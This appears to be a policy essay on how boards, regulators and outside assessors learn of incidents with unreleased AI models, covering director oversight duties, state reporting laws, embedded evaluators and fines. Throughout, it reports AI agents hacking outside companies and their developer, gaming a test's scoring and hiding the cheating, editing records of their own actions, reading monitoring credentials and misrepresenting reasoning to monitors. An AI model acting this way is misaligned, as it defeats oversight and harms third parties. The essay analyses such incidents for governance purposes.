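On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's directors fired chief executive Sam Altman, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Almost all the staff threatened to leave, and he returned as chief executive within five days. Most of the directors who had fired him left the board.

Helen Toner, one of those directors, gave examples in May 2024. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had several times given it inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety procedures. The journalist Keach Hagey describes two more cases in her 2025 book about Altman. He told the board that a safety panel OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, but the paperwork Toner requested showed approval for only one. Microsoft had also tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval.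 An independent director heard about this from an employee in a hallway, after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it.

Altman has said he disagrees with Toner's recollection. OpenAI hired a law firm, WilmerHale, which reviewed more than 30,000 documents and concluded that the firing resulted from a loss of trust between Altman and the board, not from concerns about product safety. It also found that his conduct didn't require his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. The complaint about ChatGPT is perhaps the weakest, since the company considered the launch minor and had already released similar technology.

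The GPT-4 cases are more worrying because they concern safety checks. A board that gets most of its information from the chief executive is like the investors in Dye's model, who can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news. The hallway conversation gave one director a second source by chance.

The problem in July 2026 seems to have been different, because OpenAI says some of its leaders didn't know about the message board. It isn't public whether the board of directors had heard about the messages or the two employees' emails before the break-in. OpenAI said that by July 21 the board's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the company's review.

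### The directors' duty to find out

OpenAI's main company and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, where directors have a legal duty to try to stay informed. The duty is named after Caremark, a health-care company that had to pay about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. In 1996 a Delaware judge, William Allen, wrote that directors must make a good-faith effort to ensure that the company has a system for reporting problems to them. In 2006 the state's supreme court said directors break the duty if they utterly fail to set up a reporting system, or if they have one and consciously ignore its reports.

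Shareholders rarely win such cases. Judge Allen called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff, because it requires proof of bad faith, not just carelessness. But in 2019 the court let a suit proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. Managers had received repeated reports of contamination, but the board had no food safety committee and no regular time to discuss the subject. Boeing's directors settled a similar suit for $237.5 million in 2021, after two crashes killed 346 people. In 2023 another Delaware judge ruled that executives also have an oversight duty, which includes reporting serious warning signs to their superiors or the board.

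The Blue Bell case gives the directors of an AI developer a strong reason to put safety on the agenda, but less reason to make sure that the reports they receive are good. Directors with a poor reporting system can be safer in court than directors who ignored a warning from a good one. Shareholders also sued General Motors' directors over its faulty ignition switches, and in 2015 the court dismissed the case because the company had a reporting system, even though that system hadn't brought the switches to the board's attention.

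This also affects what people write down. Shareholders can usually get board minutes before they sue. They can argue that there was no reporting system if the minutes never mention safety, or that the directors ignored a warning if the minutes record one but no response. Directors are safest when the minutes show a warning and a sensible response, so they have a legal incentive to ask questions and act on the answers.

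Shareholders can request company records before suing, so a manager who expects the board to do nothing about a warning may prefer to give it out loud or in milder words. In 2025 Delaware limited most of these requests to formal records such as minutes and board presentations. The change protects candid emails at that stage, but it also gives managers a reason to keep warnings out of the board's papers.

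It's uncertain how far the duty covers AI accidents. Delaware courts have mostly applied it to lawbreaking and have been reluctant to extend it to ordinary business risks. In 2022 a judge dismissed a case against directors of SolarWinds, a software company that Russian spies had hacked, although the complaint alleged that the board hadn't discussed cybersecurity for more than two years. A model breaking into another company might be closer to a legal violation, as might failing to file an incident report that California requires.

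### The channels that exist now

At OpenAI, a group of safety leaders called the Safety Advisory Group assesses the most capable models and advises management. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the company's safety practices. Under terms that Delaware's attorney general announced in October 2025, the committee can halt a model's release.

OpenAI employees have had an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, since April 2024. The company's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) encourages staff to discuss AI safety concerns with colleagues first and lets them take a concern to the hotline or the compliance team at any time. Compliance staff then consult experts and may pass the concern to senior leaders, the advisory group or the board committee. They can also decide that the right people have already considered it. The policy protects employees who raise concerns in good faith and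 confirms that they may go to the government without telling OpenAI first.

OpenAI's policy sets stricter requirements for handling reports of misconduct than reports of dangerous models. Someone who reports fraud can expect an acknowledgment within two business days and, in most cases, an update within 30 days. Someone who reports an AI safety concern gets no set deadline. The process for these concerns is meant to check that the right people are making the decision with enough information, and OpenAI says it isn't a formal investigation.

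That would probably have done little to help the two employees who emailed executives, since top executives were arguably the right people to tell and had already made a decision. An appeal to the board committee might have helped, but compliance staff decide whether a concern reaches it. A hotline also doesn't help with an observation like the one in May if nobody recognizes it as a concern.

OpenAI's new alert rules address that problem more directly. OpenAI says its most serious alerts now page staff at any hour, and those staff can end the experiment. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they're supposed to pause the activity. On June 27, by contrast, the staff seem to have needed a reason to stop. OpenAI also plans to define which behaviors staff must report upward and who may shut down a test. These rules should work better than a general instruction to speak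 up, as long as managers don't blame employees for pausing tests that turn out to be harmless.

Anthropic's October 2024 safety policy lets staff anonymously report suspected violations of the policy to an executive called the responsible scaling officer. Complaints about that officer's own conduct can go to the board. The officer is also supposed to update the board regularly on serious violations and trends. These updates give directors information they might not think to ask for, but a danger that the policy's writers didn't foresee might go unreported because it doesn't violate the policy.

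Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its directors. Under the 2024 policy, before releasing a newly dangerous model, Anthropic was to show the board and the trust its assessment of the model and internal feedback. The trustees are less likely than shareholders to mind a delayed launch, but they depend on the staff for facts. Nobody could have told the trust about the break-ins in early 2026, or reported them through the reporting channel, while the evidence was in unexamined test records.

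### What employees think of the unreleased models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on November 24 that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debate. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks are, and people with direct knowledge feared that executives would put profits first.

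OpenAI answered that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even when doing so was costly. It said it had already delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

The two dozen sources may not be representative, because the companies employ thousands of people and the most worried may be the most willing to talk to a reporter. Mills's "many" could mean a few dozen people or half the staff. The petition Pacing the Frontier, which Korbak and colleagues mention, is better evidence of widespread concern, since 394 OpenAI employees signed it. But someone can want slower progress without thinking that a particular model is too dangerous to release.

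The sources' general account is believable, because OpenAI had already shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over its test results, and unreleased models had caused some of the worst incidents of the summer. The decision to shelve Astra also suggests that the bad news has reached senior executives in some form. Altman and Amodei have both publicly supported limits on the pace of AI development, so they almost certainly know about their employees' fears. The employees may mean that executives know the facts but don't appreciate how serious they are. A researcher who has read hundreds of pages of a model's deceptions could easily be more alarmed than an executive who has read a one-page summary.

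Some of Mills's sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Better communication wouldn't fix this problem, because an engineer who reads the misleading version might see nothing worth reporting.

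## How outsiders could learn of incidents with unreleased models

If a developer's leaders know about an incident with an unreleased model and say nothing, outsiders could still hear of it from a victim, a testing contractor, an outside assessor, an employee, or an official who receives a legal report or demands documents. The developer could also publish after all. Most of these routes work best when the model has damaged someone else's property. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems. If they had done only that, no outsider would have lost anything or had much reason to ask questions.

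### Victims, strangers and contractors

A victim can expose an incident only if it notices the intrusion, works out whose model was responsible and chooses to speak. Hugging Face had done most of this before OpenAI contacted it, and it published a technical account on July 29, four weeks before OpenAI's. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found OpenAI's report notably less technical than Hugging Face's, which included code and evidence from Hugging Face's systems. A developer has less freedom to omit details when the victim can also publish an account.

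The two organizations that Anthropic got in touch with in July, however, hadn't noticed the break-ins. A company that does notice one may still keep quiet, because admitting it would worry its customers or because the developer has paid it to settle.

Third parties sometimes discover incidents that the victim missed, as researchers did when they came across the German wiki. They could do so because the agents had left their messages on a public website. Outsiders cannot search a developer's internal network in the same way.

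Testing contractors see more but have less reason to go public, because their customers are the companies they would be exposing. Irregular told the developers about the break-ins during its tests and left them to decide whether to tell the public. The UK's AI Security Institute, which the government funds, had less to lose and published its own account of what happened in its July test.

Contractors also have to look for incidents before they can report any. METR (2026) wrote on August 31 that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. A contractor knows only about the tests it helps run, and OpenAI itself ran the test that led to the Hugging Face breach.

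### What state laws count as an incident

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers to report a "critical safety incident" to officials, even if no one else has noticed it. The three laws define the term identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The definition has four categories, shown below with the Hugging Face breach as a test case. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them has the model.

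| Category | Did the breach fit? |
|---|---|
| Theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that causes death or bodily injury | No. Nobody was hurt, and no theft of weights is known |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage | No. The damage came nowhere near this |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury | No. OpenAI arguably lost control, but nobody was hurt |
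| A model's deception of its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Unclear, because the law adds further conditions |

The deception category covers deception only if it happens outside a test designed to bring out such behavior and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena considered each condition in July, when outsiders knew little about what the agents had done. The agents had got around OpenAI's restrictions and used stolen information to do their task, which might count as deceiving OpenAI, but they might also have used every available means without hiding anything. The exception for tests probably didn't apply, because OpenAI had set out to measure hacking ability in a closed environment and hadn't planned an attack on a real company. Catastrophic risk was the hardest condition to meet, because the breach injured nobody and did limited financial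 damage, far short of an event that kills 50 people. OpenAI was therefore arguably not required to report the breach, as California officials also concluded.

Evidence from August makes it easier to argue that the agents were deceptive. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that agents had researched how to change or delete the records of their own actions. About 7% of the evaluated transcripts contained successful falsifications, all small. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agents also read credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the June alert. A lawyer for OpenAI could reply that the agents' behavior was mainly aimed at fooling the program that scored their test, not the staff who monitored them. The question about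 catastrophic risk would remain either way.

Arnold and Llerena object that a company often can't tell whether an event involved deception or signaled a greater danger until somebody investigates it. A report to the state is supposed to prompt that investigation, but the law requires a report only if the company already knows the answers.

The laws cover even fewer incidents when nobody outside the company is involved. An intrusion into the developer's own systems could count as a reportable incident only if it involved deception. Most alarming findings don't count at all, because the laws make an exception for tests designed to bring out the behavior. Even if a model deceived its testers in every run of such a test, the developer would not have to file an incident report with the state.

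When a developer has to report an incident, the report can be very brief. California asks for the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer sends the report confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days of discovering the incident.

SB 53 also requires some reporting even when no incident has occurred. The largest developers must send the same office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule. This is one of the few American rules aimed directly at internally deployed models. But the summaries needn't mention any particular incident, and the public has no right to see them.

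Arnold and Llerena warn that a company has a reason to assess less when a reporting duty depends on a risk assessment and the law sets no minimum standard for that assessment. They also find it confusing that some state laws limit whom officials may share such information with, since the federal government might be best able to use it.

### Europe and models that nobody can buy

People disagree about whether European rules cover unreleased models. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission without undue delay. The code of practice that OpenAI signed gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. But Constantin points out that these rules may not cover the prototype that carried out most of the Hugging Face breach.

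The Act's wording supports that doubt, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. OpenAI never meant to put this prototype on the market.

However, OpenAI might have had to report the incident because GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells, took part in the same attack. The Act also requires a developer to notify the Commission about a very large model once it knows the training will pass a set amount of computing, which can be before the model is finished. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer's duties last for a model's whole life, starting with its main training run.

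A passage in the Act's preamble suggests that a model used only inside a company is exempt from the rules if that use isn't essential to providing a product or service and doesn't affect people's rights. A developer that relies on an unreleased model to build its products might therefore be covered, though that argument is weaker for a prototype in a hacking test.

The Act also counts an incident as serious only if it involves something like a death, serious damage to property, a breach of fundamental rights or major disruption of essential infrastructure. OpenAI's agents did nothing like that on the German wiki, yet OpenAI sent the Commission a report about the incident. Companies may therefore report more than the law requires, perhaps to stay on good terms with a regulator, but the public can't read OpenAI's report either.

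### Subpoenas, leaks and changes of heart

Officials can subpoena internal records that no reporting law covers, but they need a reason to do so. Alabama's subpoena and the Federal Trade Commission's demands came only after OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted to incidents. A demand about one break-in may not cover another, and even a demand for every security incident since January could omit a near miss that an engineer had recorded as a software bug. Lawyers might also withhold the most useful analysis as privileged. Investigators usually keep the documents to themselves until they sue, so the public could wait years to see them.

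Leaks can expose an incident that harmed no outsider, because the company's own staff witnessed it. People who talked to reporters supplied much of what the public knows about OpenAI's silence over the wiki and the two employees who warned executives. But an employee has to recognize that an event matters and be willing to risk their job to disclose it. If only six people saw a test go wrong, the company can quickly work out who talked. SB 53 protects some safety staff who warn the authorities about catastrophic dangers, but it doesn't protect them for talking to journalists. Leaks also tend to come without the underlying records, which makes them easy to dispute.

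Developers have been the main source of information about incidents that harmed no one outside the company, including the six cases that OpenAI published in September. OpenAI disclosed the intrusion into its own systems while it was already explaining the Hugging Face breach. Without that breach, OpenAI would have faced much less pressure to mention the intrusion. Voluntary disclosure also misses anything a company hasn't looked for, and presumably some of the worst things it has found.

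### Six days at OpenAI

Outside investigators can check a company's story against its records if the company lets them in. METR and Redwood Research sent three people, Wijk and two colleagues, to OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit, from the evening of July 29 to the evening of July 31. It invited them back on August 5 and 6, after they questioned how it had assembled the data, and again on August 15 and 16 to give them a fuller set of transcripts.

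The return visits improved the report. On the last one, the investigators learned that a word the agents kept using was an agent's name. They had thought it referred to a phase of a project.

OpenAI chose the dates the investigation would cover, June 26 to July 13. The earlier incidents in training, the break-in to OpenAI's own systems and the company's handling of the affair were out of scope, so the investigators couldn't check the parts of the story that might embarrass OpenAI's managers most. They also didn't see OpenAI's own report before it was published and didn't vouch for it.

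OpenAI agreed from the start that the outside investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other information that wasn't already public. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. They said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they had noted it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, partly because they had far too many transcripts to read themselves. They left much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

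The investigation still gave the public new information about the attack. Forlini writes that most press accounts had described it as an attempt to steal the answers to a test. The investigators found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, so they could make their cheating look legitimate. Trying to hide cheating is arguably more alarming than the cheating itself, and OpenAI let the investigators publish this finding.

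Wijk and colleagues called the exercise "an excellent precedent" and praised OpenAI for answering questions and sharing more data. They also admitted to a conflict that any invited investigator faces. They said that knowing their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future had influenced judgment calls in drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. One online critic blamed OpenAI for imposing such restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The critic wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates plane crashes without needing the airline's permission.

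The Decoder reports that METR has asked for more access next time so it can search training data for similar incidents. Such a search might have led the investigators to the messages that OpenAI's staff noticed in May.

### Assessors who stay

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator with ongoing access inside a developer under agreed terms. Such an assessor could notice an incident that nobody has announced, whereas the team at OpenAI in July came to investigate one it already knew about. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

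METR had already tried regular checks that didn't depend on a product launch. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), developers gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how those models were monitored. METR could publish only the private information that the developers approved.

In September 2026, Amodei promised that Anthropic would give embedded evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. Their job would include reporting incidents, according to the passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI that month.

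Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had started work on those terms. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six people and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Anthropic can, however, require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

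OpenAI chose four assessors and gave each a narrower task. The table compares the arrangements, using OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Assessor | Scope | Redaction and publication |
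|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments, with employee-like access for six people | Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto a report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert controls in training, tests or internal use; six people for four months | Two public reports; OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
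| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a study of its monitors likely to follow | Can publish; OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests; six weeks from early December | One public report, with no results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings |

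Transluce's restriction matters most for unreleased models. If its staff found that an internal prototype was deceiving testers, they couldn't publish the result, but they could tell the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, which will receive the unredacted report. Transluce's work may therefore alert the directors to more problems than it reveals to the public.

Under its terms, Apollo couldn't publish an incident that an OpenAI employee mentioned in casual conversation unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo found independent evidence. Apollo could still report that OpenAI had refused to confirm something, so readers would at least know where to ask questions.

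In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who helped find the wiki posts, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which would discourage anyone who wanted to report a manager. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to talk to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

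OpenAI can also ask for publication delays. In September it said assessors should allow time to fix problems before publishing, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay makes sense for a flaw that an attacker could exploit, but it's harder to justify for an incident that is already over, unless the same fault could cause another incident.

METR's work at Anthropic shows what a company may let an outside assessor publish when it has the right to redact. METR spent eleven weeks there, until October 29, and published its results a week later. It used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their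 earlier rate, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also disagreed publicly with Anthropic. It accepted that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This alarming finding about a company's internal progress became public even though Anthropic could have redacted any private information behind it. Most of the work took place before Anthropic announced employee-like access, so it can't show how well the newer arrangement works.

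Gyges had argued in September that METR couldn't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it had too few people, close social ties to AI companies' staff, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR's willingness to disagree eases some of the worry about social ties, but not the worry about authority. An assessor that publishes something damaging may not be given access again, so it may hold back even if the company can't veto what it publishes.

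Redactions create a different problem, because readers have to trust the assessor's judgment about evidence they can't see. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues against relying on such judgment while there is no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI. She was one of the three investigators at OpenAI, so she knows how much an outsider's report can leave out.

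### How likely exposure is

In the earlier model, a selfish developer that gained nothing from disclosure hid an incident unless it thought the chance of exposure was above 40%. Suppose a victim, a leak and a subpoena each have an independent 15% chance of exposing an incident. All three fail 61% of the time (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85), so the chance of exposure is 39%. With the earlier figures, hiding costs $193 million on average and disclosing costs $200 million, so the developer hides the incident.

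Adding an embedded assessor as a fourth route, also with a 15% chance of exposing the incident, raises the total chance of exposure to 48%. Hiding the incident then costs $239 million, which is enough to change the decision.

An assessor's chance of exposing an incident depends on what it is allowed to publish as well as what it sees. A 15% chance could mean that it discovers half of all incidents but can publish only 30% of those. If it could publish all of them, its own chance would rise to 50% and the overall chance of exposure to 69%. Better publication terms could therefore raise the overall chance more than adding another assessor with the same restrictions.

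In practice, the routes aren't independent, because the same facts can make several of them fail. If on-call staff decide an alert is normal, there may be nothing to leak, no record to subpoena and no incident to report to California. In the extreme case, all four routes depend on the same alert and succeed or fail together, so the chance of exposure is still only 15%.

The chance of exposure also depends on whether the incident harmed an outsider. Suppose half of incidents harm an outsider, and each of the four routes has a 25% chance of exposing those and a 5% chance of exposing the rest. The average for each route is still 15%, but the overall chance of exposure is 68% for incidents that harm an outsider and 19% for those that don't. A developer usually knows whether an outsider was harmed, so on these numbers it would announce a break-in at another company and hide one in its own systems.

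Exposure of one incident can also make others more likely to come out, as OpenAI's July announcement did. A developer that in June considered only whether its own victims, staff or regulators would expose an incident would have missed the largest factor, a competitor's announcement the next month.

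## Rules that change the choice between silence and disclosure

A developer that cares only about money compares the cost of disclosing an incident with the cost of getting caught hiding it, multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Lawmakers can change both costs and the chance of getting caught. The table starts from the earlier invented figures, in which disclosing costs $200 million and brings no benefit, and getting caught costs $300 million more. The last column gives the chance of getting caught above which disclosing is cheaper.

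| Rule | What changes | Break-even chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 40% |
| $1 million fine for hiding | Getting caught costs slightly more | 39.9% |
| $500 million fine for hiding | Getting caught costs twice as much | 20% |
| Safe harbor that halves the cost of disclosing | Disclosing costs $100 million | 20% |
| Ban on using reports in court, saving a quarter of that cost | Disclosing costs $150 million | 30% |
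| Required testing | The company can't cheaply stay ignorant | 40% |
| Outside audits | Exposure becomes likelier | 40% |
| Twice the liability for the incident itself | Disclosing and getting caught each cost $200 million more | 57% |

The table has no separate row for a duty to report, because that duty's effect on a selfish company depends on the fine for breaking it and on whether anyone would notice a missing report.

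### Duties to report by a deadline

The main advantage of a duty to disclose is that it binds everyone, so a candid company no longer looks worse than a rival that would otherwise have kept quiet. A deadline also stops a company from delaying disclosure by investigating until people lose interest.

Officials and insurers would also get data they can't collect now. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, compare AI with cybersecurity, where American companies long had to report thefts of personal data but not most other attacks. Few companies reported the other attacks voluntarily, so insurers at first covered little except data thefts. In 2019 and 2020, a surge in claims from ransomware attacks, which lock victims' files until they pay, surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

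A reporting duty must define what to report, and companies can arrange their paperwork so that incidents fall outside the definition. The definition in state law probably would not have covered the Hugging Face breach. Another difficulty, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, is that a system for learning from mistakes usually needs the opposite design from one for punishing them. People won't volunteer reports to an agency that may fine them. Few systems in other industries serve both purposes, so governments may need two separate systems.

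The same paper cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the Federal Aviation Administration, which doesn't require airlines to report them. That is a high rate for a voluntary system, but airlines face little risk of being sued over a bird strike. The more useful lesson may be that airlines aren't the only ones who report. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the database and added detail to another 7% that others had also submitted. If a reporting law had covered both Irregular and the developers that hired it, officials would have had two accounts of the spring break-ins to compare.

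### Compulsory crash reports

Technology companies already have a similar duty to report car crashes. In June 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered about a hundred companies to report crashes of cars with automated driving or driver assistance, which helps steer and brake while a human stays in charge. A crash counted if the system had been on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. Companies had one day to report the most serious crashes, such as those that killed someone or sent someone to a hospital, and ten days to update the report. Operators of automated cars also had to report minor crashes every month.

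An amendment that took effect in June 2025 extended the one-day deadline to five days. It also ended the requirement to report automated-driving crashes with less than $1,000 in damage, and driver-assistance crashes that counted as serious only because a car needed towing.

In the first ten and a half months, companies reported 392 crashes involving driver assistance and 130 involving automated driving. Reuters reported in December 2024 that the agency had received data on more than 2,700 crashes, and that the data had contributed to ten investigations and nine recalls. Officials had few other ways to get this information, because police reports often don't mention whether a driver-assistance system was on.

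The data couldn't show which system was safest. Tesla accounted for 273 of the first 392 driver-assistance crashes, but the order didn't require companies to report how many miles their customers had driven with the system on. Tesla's cars also sent crash data to the company automatically, while some other manufacturers learned of crashes only when a customer complained, so Tesla's total partly reflected better detection. Nor did a report establish that the system had caused the crash. Companies could ask the agency to keep crash descriptions confidential, and Tesla withheld most of its own from the public.

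A rule for AI could avoid the first problem by asking developers how many test runs they had carried out and what share they had monitored. The lack of witnesses would be harder to make up for. A serious crash leaves a damaged car and usually a police file, so NHTSA has some chance of noticing a missing or incomplete report. Cruise's $1.5 million federal fine was for leaving the dragging out of crash reports filed under this order. In August 2025 the agency began examining why Tesla had filed many reports months late. Tesla blamed a data-collection fault that it said it had fixed. If an unreleased model broke into its own developer's servers, a regulator would have no police file to compare with the developer's account.

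### Fines for hiding

California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, including for failing to report an incident. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that the cap applies even after a catastrophe with dozens of deaths or billions of dollars in losses. The cap doesn't limit what victims can win under other laws.

The maximum fine of $1 million is tiny for the largest developers. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. The fine is one thirty-thousandth of that $30 billion, and about 2% of the roughly $50 million that disclosing a break-in like those of 2026 might cost. With the larger figures in the table, a developer that put the chance of exposure at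 20% would disclose only if the fine were at least $500 million.

The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual sales on developers of general-purpose models. For a company with $50 billion in sales, the maximum is $1.5 billion. If the company believed that regulators would impose that much, the break-even chance would fall to 10%.

Even a small fine for hiding an incident can lead a company to disclose it, because the fine makes hiding it illegal. A company lawyer who might have advised silence now has to advise reporting it, and directors who knowingly let the company break the law risk a lawsuit from shareholders.

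One drawback of bigger fines is that they give companies more reason to argue that an event falls outside the definition, or not to investigate it. Fines also do little if the government doesn't impose them. A 2007 law requires the sponsors of many American clinical trials to post their results within a year of finishing, and lets the government fine them more than $10,000 a day. The government had not yet fined anyone in 2020, when Nicholas DeVito and colleagues found that sponsors had posted results for 64% of the 4,209 trials then due, and on time for 41%.

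### Safe harbors and limits on using reports in court

A safe harbor lowers the cost of disclosure without lowering the cost of getting caught. In the table, halving the cost of disclosure has as much effect as a $500 million fine, and companies are more likely to accept it. Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues quote a 2023 proposal by Kris Shrishak for a confidential system for reporting AI near misses. A company that reported one would get limited immunity from fines, much as American pilots do, and proof of submission to show regulators if something worse happened later. Shrishak wanted a trusted third party to run the system because it could issue that proof and then remove the company's name before a regulator saw the report.

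But a company that pays less for its accidents has less reason to prevent them. Suppose a safeguard costs $15 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of an incident by ten percentage points. If an incident costs $200 million, the safeguard saves $20 million a year on average and is worth buying. If a safe harbor cuts the cost of an incident to $100 million, the safeguard saves only $10 million a year and the company does without it. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by waiving only the government's fines, so that victims still get paid, and by excluding reckless conduct.

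Environmental law offers some evidence. Since 1995 the Environmental Protection Agency has waived or reduced penalties for companies that find their own violations, report them promptly and fix them. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico found in 2004 that the violations companies reported were typically minor compared with those the agency found itself, and many were paperwork failures. In 2011, however, Michael Toffel and Jodi Short found that plants that reported their own violations went on to have fewer accidental toxic releases. Both findings can be true, and the plants that report may simply be the more careful ones. An AI safe harbor might likewise collect mostly reports of minor problems, which would still be useful if they revealed a fault that several developers shared.

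Lawmakers could also let companies report incidents without giving plaintiffs a written admission. A 2022 federal law does this for cyberattacks on essential services. Once its rules take effect, companies will have 72 hours to report a major attack, and nobody will be able to obtain the report through discovery or use it as evidence in court. Plaintiffs will still be able to demand the underlying logs and question the staff. At least for the report sent to the government, this protection answers McGregor's worry that the most honest account of an accident is also the most dangerous to write.

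It's less clear how much money a company saves when its report can't be used as evidence in court. Many American states stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence. Benjamin McMichael and colleagues found in 2019 that these laws didn't reduce lawsuits, and that doctors who don't usually perform surgery were sued more often after the laws passed. One explanation is that an apology tells patients about a mistake they hadn't noticed, which they can then prove by other means. But an earlier study by Benjamin Ho and Elaine Liu found that the laws led to faster settlements in severe cases. For an AI developer, the first public notice of a break-in may well do more legal damage than the wording of the report, and a ban on using the report in court wouldn't change that.

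### Required testing

If developers must report what their tests reveal but are not required to test, they have less reason to test, because they can no longer keep a bad result private. A minimum testing rule counters this by penalizing developers that don't look for problems. It might require them to search the records of every hacking exercise for connections to the outside world, or to monitor every training run above a certain size.

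The fine for not searching would have to be large. Using the earlier figures and a 24% chance of exposure, an incident costs the company an average of $120 million if it knows about the incident and $48 million if it doesn't. If there is a 30% chance that its records contain such an incident, and searching them costs $10 million, the search leaves the company about $32 million worse off on average. If inspectors catch half of the companies that skip the search, the fine has to exceed $63 million to make searching worthwhile, which is far above SB 53's cap.

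Regulators also have to know what to require. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Companies can also cheat on a fixed test. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that recognized the official emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust only while it was running. AI models can recognize tests too, even when nobody at the company intends them to. A rule requiring developers to search their records is harder to defeat this way than one requiring them to pass a test.

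DeVito and colleagues could count missing results only because sponsors had to register their clinical trials near the start. If AI developers also had to register dangerous tests with an agency before running them, the agency would know which results to ask for.

### Outside audits and the White House Accord

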